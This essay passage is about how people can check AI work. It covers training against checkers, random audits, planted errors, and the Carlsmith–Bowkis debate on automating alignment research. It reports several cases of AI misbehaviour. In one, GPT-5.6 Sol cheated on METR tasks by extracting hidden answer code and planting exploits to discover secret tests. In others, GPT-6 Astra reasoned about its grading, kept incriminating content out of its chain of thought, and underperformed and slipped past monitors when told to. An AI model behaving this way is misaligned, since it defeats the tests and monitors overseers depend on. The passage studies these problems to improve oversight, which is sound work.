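Developers use checkers to train models as well as to test them. A model that earns reward whenever a checker accepts its work will learn to produce work that the checker accepts. Training this way is similar to retrying until the checker accepts an answer, except that the model keeps what it has learned.

Suppose a model makes 100 faulty arguments in every 1,000, and the checker misses 20 of them. Training removes 95% of the faults that the checker detects, but it has no effect on the others:

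| Per 1,000 arguments | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the checker detects | 80 | 4 |
| Faults the checker misses | 20 | 20 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 83% |

The model has improved a great deal, but less than its record suggests. A developer who still assumes a 20% miss rate will see four faults and estimate a total of five, when there are 24. The gap could be wider if some faults make an argument more persuasive, because training may then increase them.

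Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors that remain in AI-written research to be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, because training optimises a model for approval. Human researchers also want approval, but they are less heavily optimised for it.

A measurement from June 2026 illustrates how much can depend on catching such behaviour. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

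GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests were. The result depends on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
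|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The first figure depends on METR having caught the cheating, since any it missed counts as a success. The episode doesn't establish that training against a checker caused the behaviour, and METR notes that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

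METR took some comfort from the misbehaviour being fairly open, reasoning that if it and OpenAI could see this much, they would probably also have noticed something worse. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. It credits OpenAI with not training the model against its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, since such training would reward the model for hiding its intentions. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

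A good record is more informative if the checker played no part in training. That advantage fades if the developer keeps adjusting the model until it passes this checker too.

### Behaviour under test

A system may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the work. If the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean, OpenAI calls this "oversight gaming".

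One of OpenAI's tests used difficult problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and left a second, forbidden target in the software that ran the test. GPT-5.6 Sol went for this target most of the time, but GPT-6 Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* (2026) objects that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half the runs, and that the set-up was probably easy to recognise.

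If a model notices that it is being tested, its results may not reflect its ordinary behaviour, though it might have behaved just as well without noticing. If the model mentioned its grading in 150 of 300 clean runs, a cautious reader could set those runs aside, which would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to 2%. Even 2% may be too low, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. On 9 September OpenAI added a note to the system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

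Reading the chain of thought is one way to find out why a model behaved well, but it works less well on Astra than on its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) says Astra is better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.1% for control over its chain of thought and Astra scored 60.9%.

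OpenAI stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage of the system card saying that OpenAI's standard evaluations also found a smaller amount of incriminating information in the chain of thought than with earlier models. The card describes the decrease as "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

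This makes some of the good news about Astra harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It may well have misbehaved half as often, but the flags would also halve with no change in behaviour if a monitor noticed 80% of the older model's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's. Those rates are invented, and the detection rate would probably fall less for a monitor that also sees a model's actions. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of auditing models that don't rely only on the chain of thought.

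The problem may get worse. Fortune (2026) reports that outside experts were more alarmed about Astra's architecture, which uses looped transformers, than about its reasoning. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could not follow a model's reasoning steps at all.

### Random audits and planted errors

The simplest way to fix an unrepresentative record is to check a random sample of the system's real work. Experts examine a few finished answers far more thoroughly than usual. Because the sample is random, it represents the whole, including awkward problems nobody would have chosen as a test. The system also has no artificial test to recognise, provided that the auditor chooses the answers only after the system has finished.

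Mathematicians could check a random sample of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. At the pace of First Proof's referees, checking 60 would take about 90 days of expert time. If none of the 60 had a serious fault, the upper limit on the share of seriously faulty manuscripts in the whole collection would be about 5%. If six did, the best estimate of that share would be 10%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 20%. Specialists who choose manuscripts by interest can't draw either conclusion, however many they read.

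Random audits usually miss rare disasters. If one answer in 10,000 is catastrophic, an audit of 300 will miss all such answers 97% of the time. Audits also reveal little about a small category of work. If 3% of a system's answers concern policy, a random 300 will include about nine, and nine clean answers only put the failure rate below 28%. The auditor can fix this by sampling more heavily from that category. But no sampling method lets an auditor grade a philosophical argument if experts don't know the correct verdict.

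Planting errors is a way to estimate a checker's miss rate. If the checker catches 80 of 100 planted errors, its miss rate is about 20%, and probably no more than 29%. If it finds no errors in 300 trials of the system, we can use the higher figure to estimate that the system's failure rate is below about 1.4%.

This works only if the planted errors resemble real ones. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make mistakes that no human would. For example, an AI doing research might test another model for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and name the file scheming_test.py, so the model can tell from the name what the test is for. People planting errors are unlikely to think of this mistake. Errors that models have actually made are better test material, but they go out of date. In the training example above, errors collected before training would still give a miss rate of 20%,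 although the checker misses 83% of the errors that remain after training.

### Whether skill carries over

Another reply is that reasoning is partly a general skill. A philosophical argument contains quotations, logical steps and claims about cases, and people can check many of these even if they can't check the conclusion. A model that often fails on these parts doesn't deserve trust on the argument as a whole. Doing well on them is some evidence in its favour, but it doesn't test the model's judgement about which considerations matter most.

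Researchers can also test whether a model's skill carries over to harder problems. Suppose they can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a model only on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to expect that a model trained on levels 1 and 2 will manage level 3. In forecasting, one-month and one-year predictions could serve as levels 1 and 2, and ten-year predictions as level 3.

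OpenAI used a similar design to test a different skill, Astra's ability to resist prompts written to get around its safety training. Half of the prompts in each set came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data, and Astra still refused at high rates. This is evidence that its learning carried over to new attacks, but OpenAI could tell whether each refusal was correct. The step to level 3 is harder because nobody can mark the answers there, and the skill may stop carrying over at that level.

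### Carlsmith's case for automating alignment research

Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, applies these ideas to a case where errors could be disastrous. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Carlsmith thinks there may be too much of it for humans to finish in time, so AI systems will have to do a lot of the work and people will have to judge its quality.

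He distinguishes between judging an output and judging the process behind it. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same details would be much weaker evidence. A code review may catch an employee's innocent mistakes but miss the bugs he is trying to hide, so a manager also needs some evidence about the employee's intentions.

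Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, they mostly check whether a number has improved. In what he calls normal science, they rely on experiments and mathematics, and have a good record of reaching agreement. In conceptual work such as philosophy and futurism, they can do little except think about the question, and their record is much weaker. Much alignment research is normal science, so he proposes automating that first, then using the automated research to study how well AI systems' skills transfer to conceptual work.

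He is somewhat reassured that companies need to solve similar evaluation problems to automate biology or business strategy. The systems also need only match the best human researchers at first, which makes their work easier to judge than a superintelligence's. But he admits that a mistake in the case for a model's safety, unlike a failed training run, might not allow a second try.

A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* on the forum LessWrong argues that this asymmetry may be permanent, because progress in AI capabilities eventually shows up in objective measures such as revenue, while only fallible human judgement can evaluate alignment.

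Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make a more detailed case against plans like Carlsmith's. They assume the AI researchers aren't scheming, and argue that the work could still produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment. One reason is that researchers can't safely give a dangerous model a chance to do serious harm and see what happens. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much these reveal.

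Another reason is that the pieces of evidence can share errors, just as checkers can. If there is a 5% chance that all the studies depend on a false assumption that makes a dangerous model look safe, adding more such studies won't reduce the risk below 5%.

Scientists have corrected shared errors before. Physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible aether until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can count on this, because a mistake might be exposed only by releasing a dangerous system. The plan also has to work repeatedly, with each generation of AI helping to assess the next. If each handover has a 97% chance of being sound, the chance that ten in a row are all sound is only about 74%.

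Both sides agree that the two main options are to give human judges better help and to understand how skills carry over from easier tasks. Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks people can evaluate the experimental work he would start with. Bowkis and colleagues reply that even this work involves many judgement calls, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a test run. This objection is serious because errors in the early experiments would affect the evidence about everything that follows.

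The plan could still work, since researchers could audit a random sample of those judgement calls and measure how often experts overturn them. Carlsmith also hopes that tools for examining a model's thoughts and motives will support the evidence from its behaviour. Astra was a step backwards for the part of that evidence that comes from reading the chain of thought.
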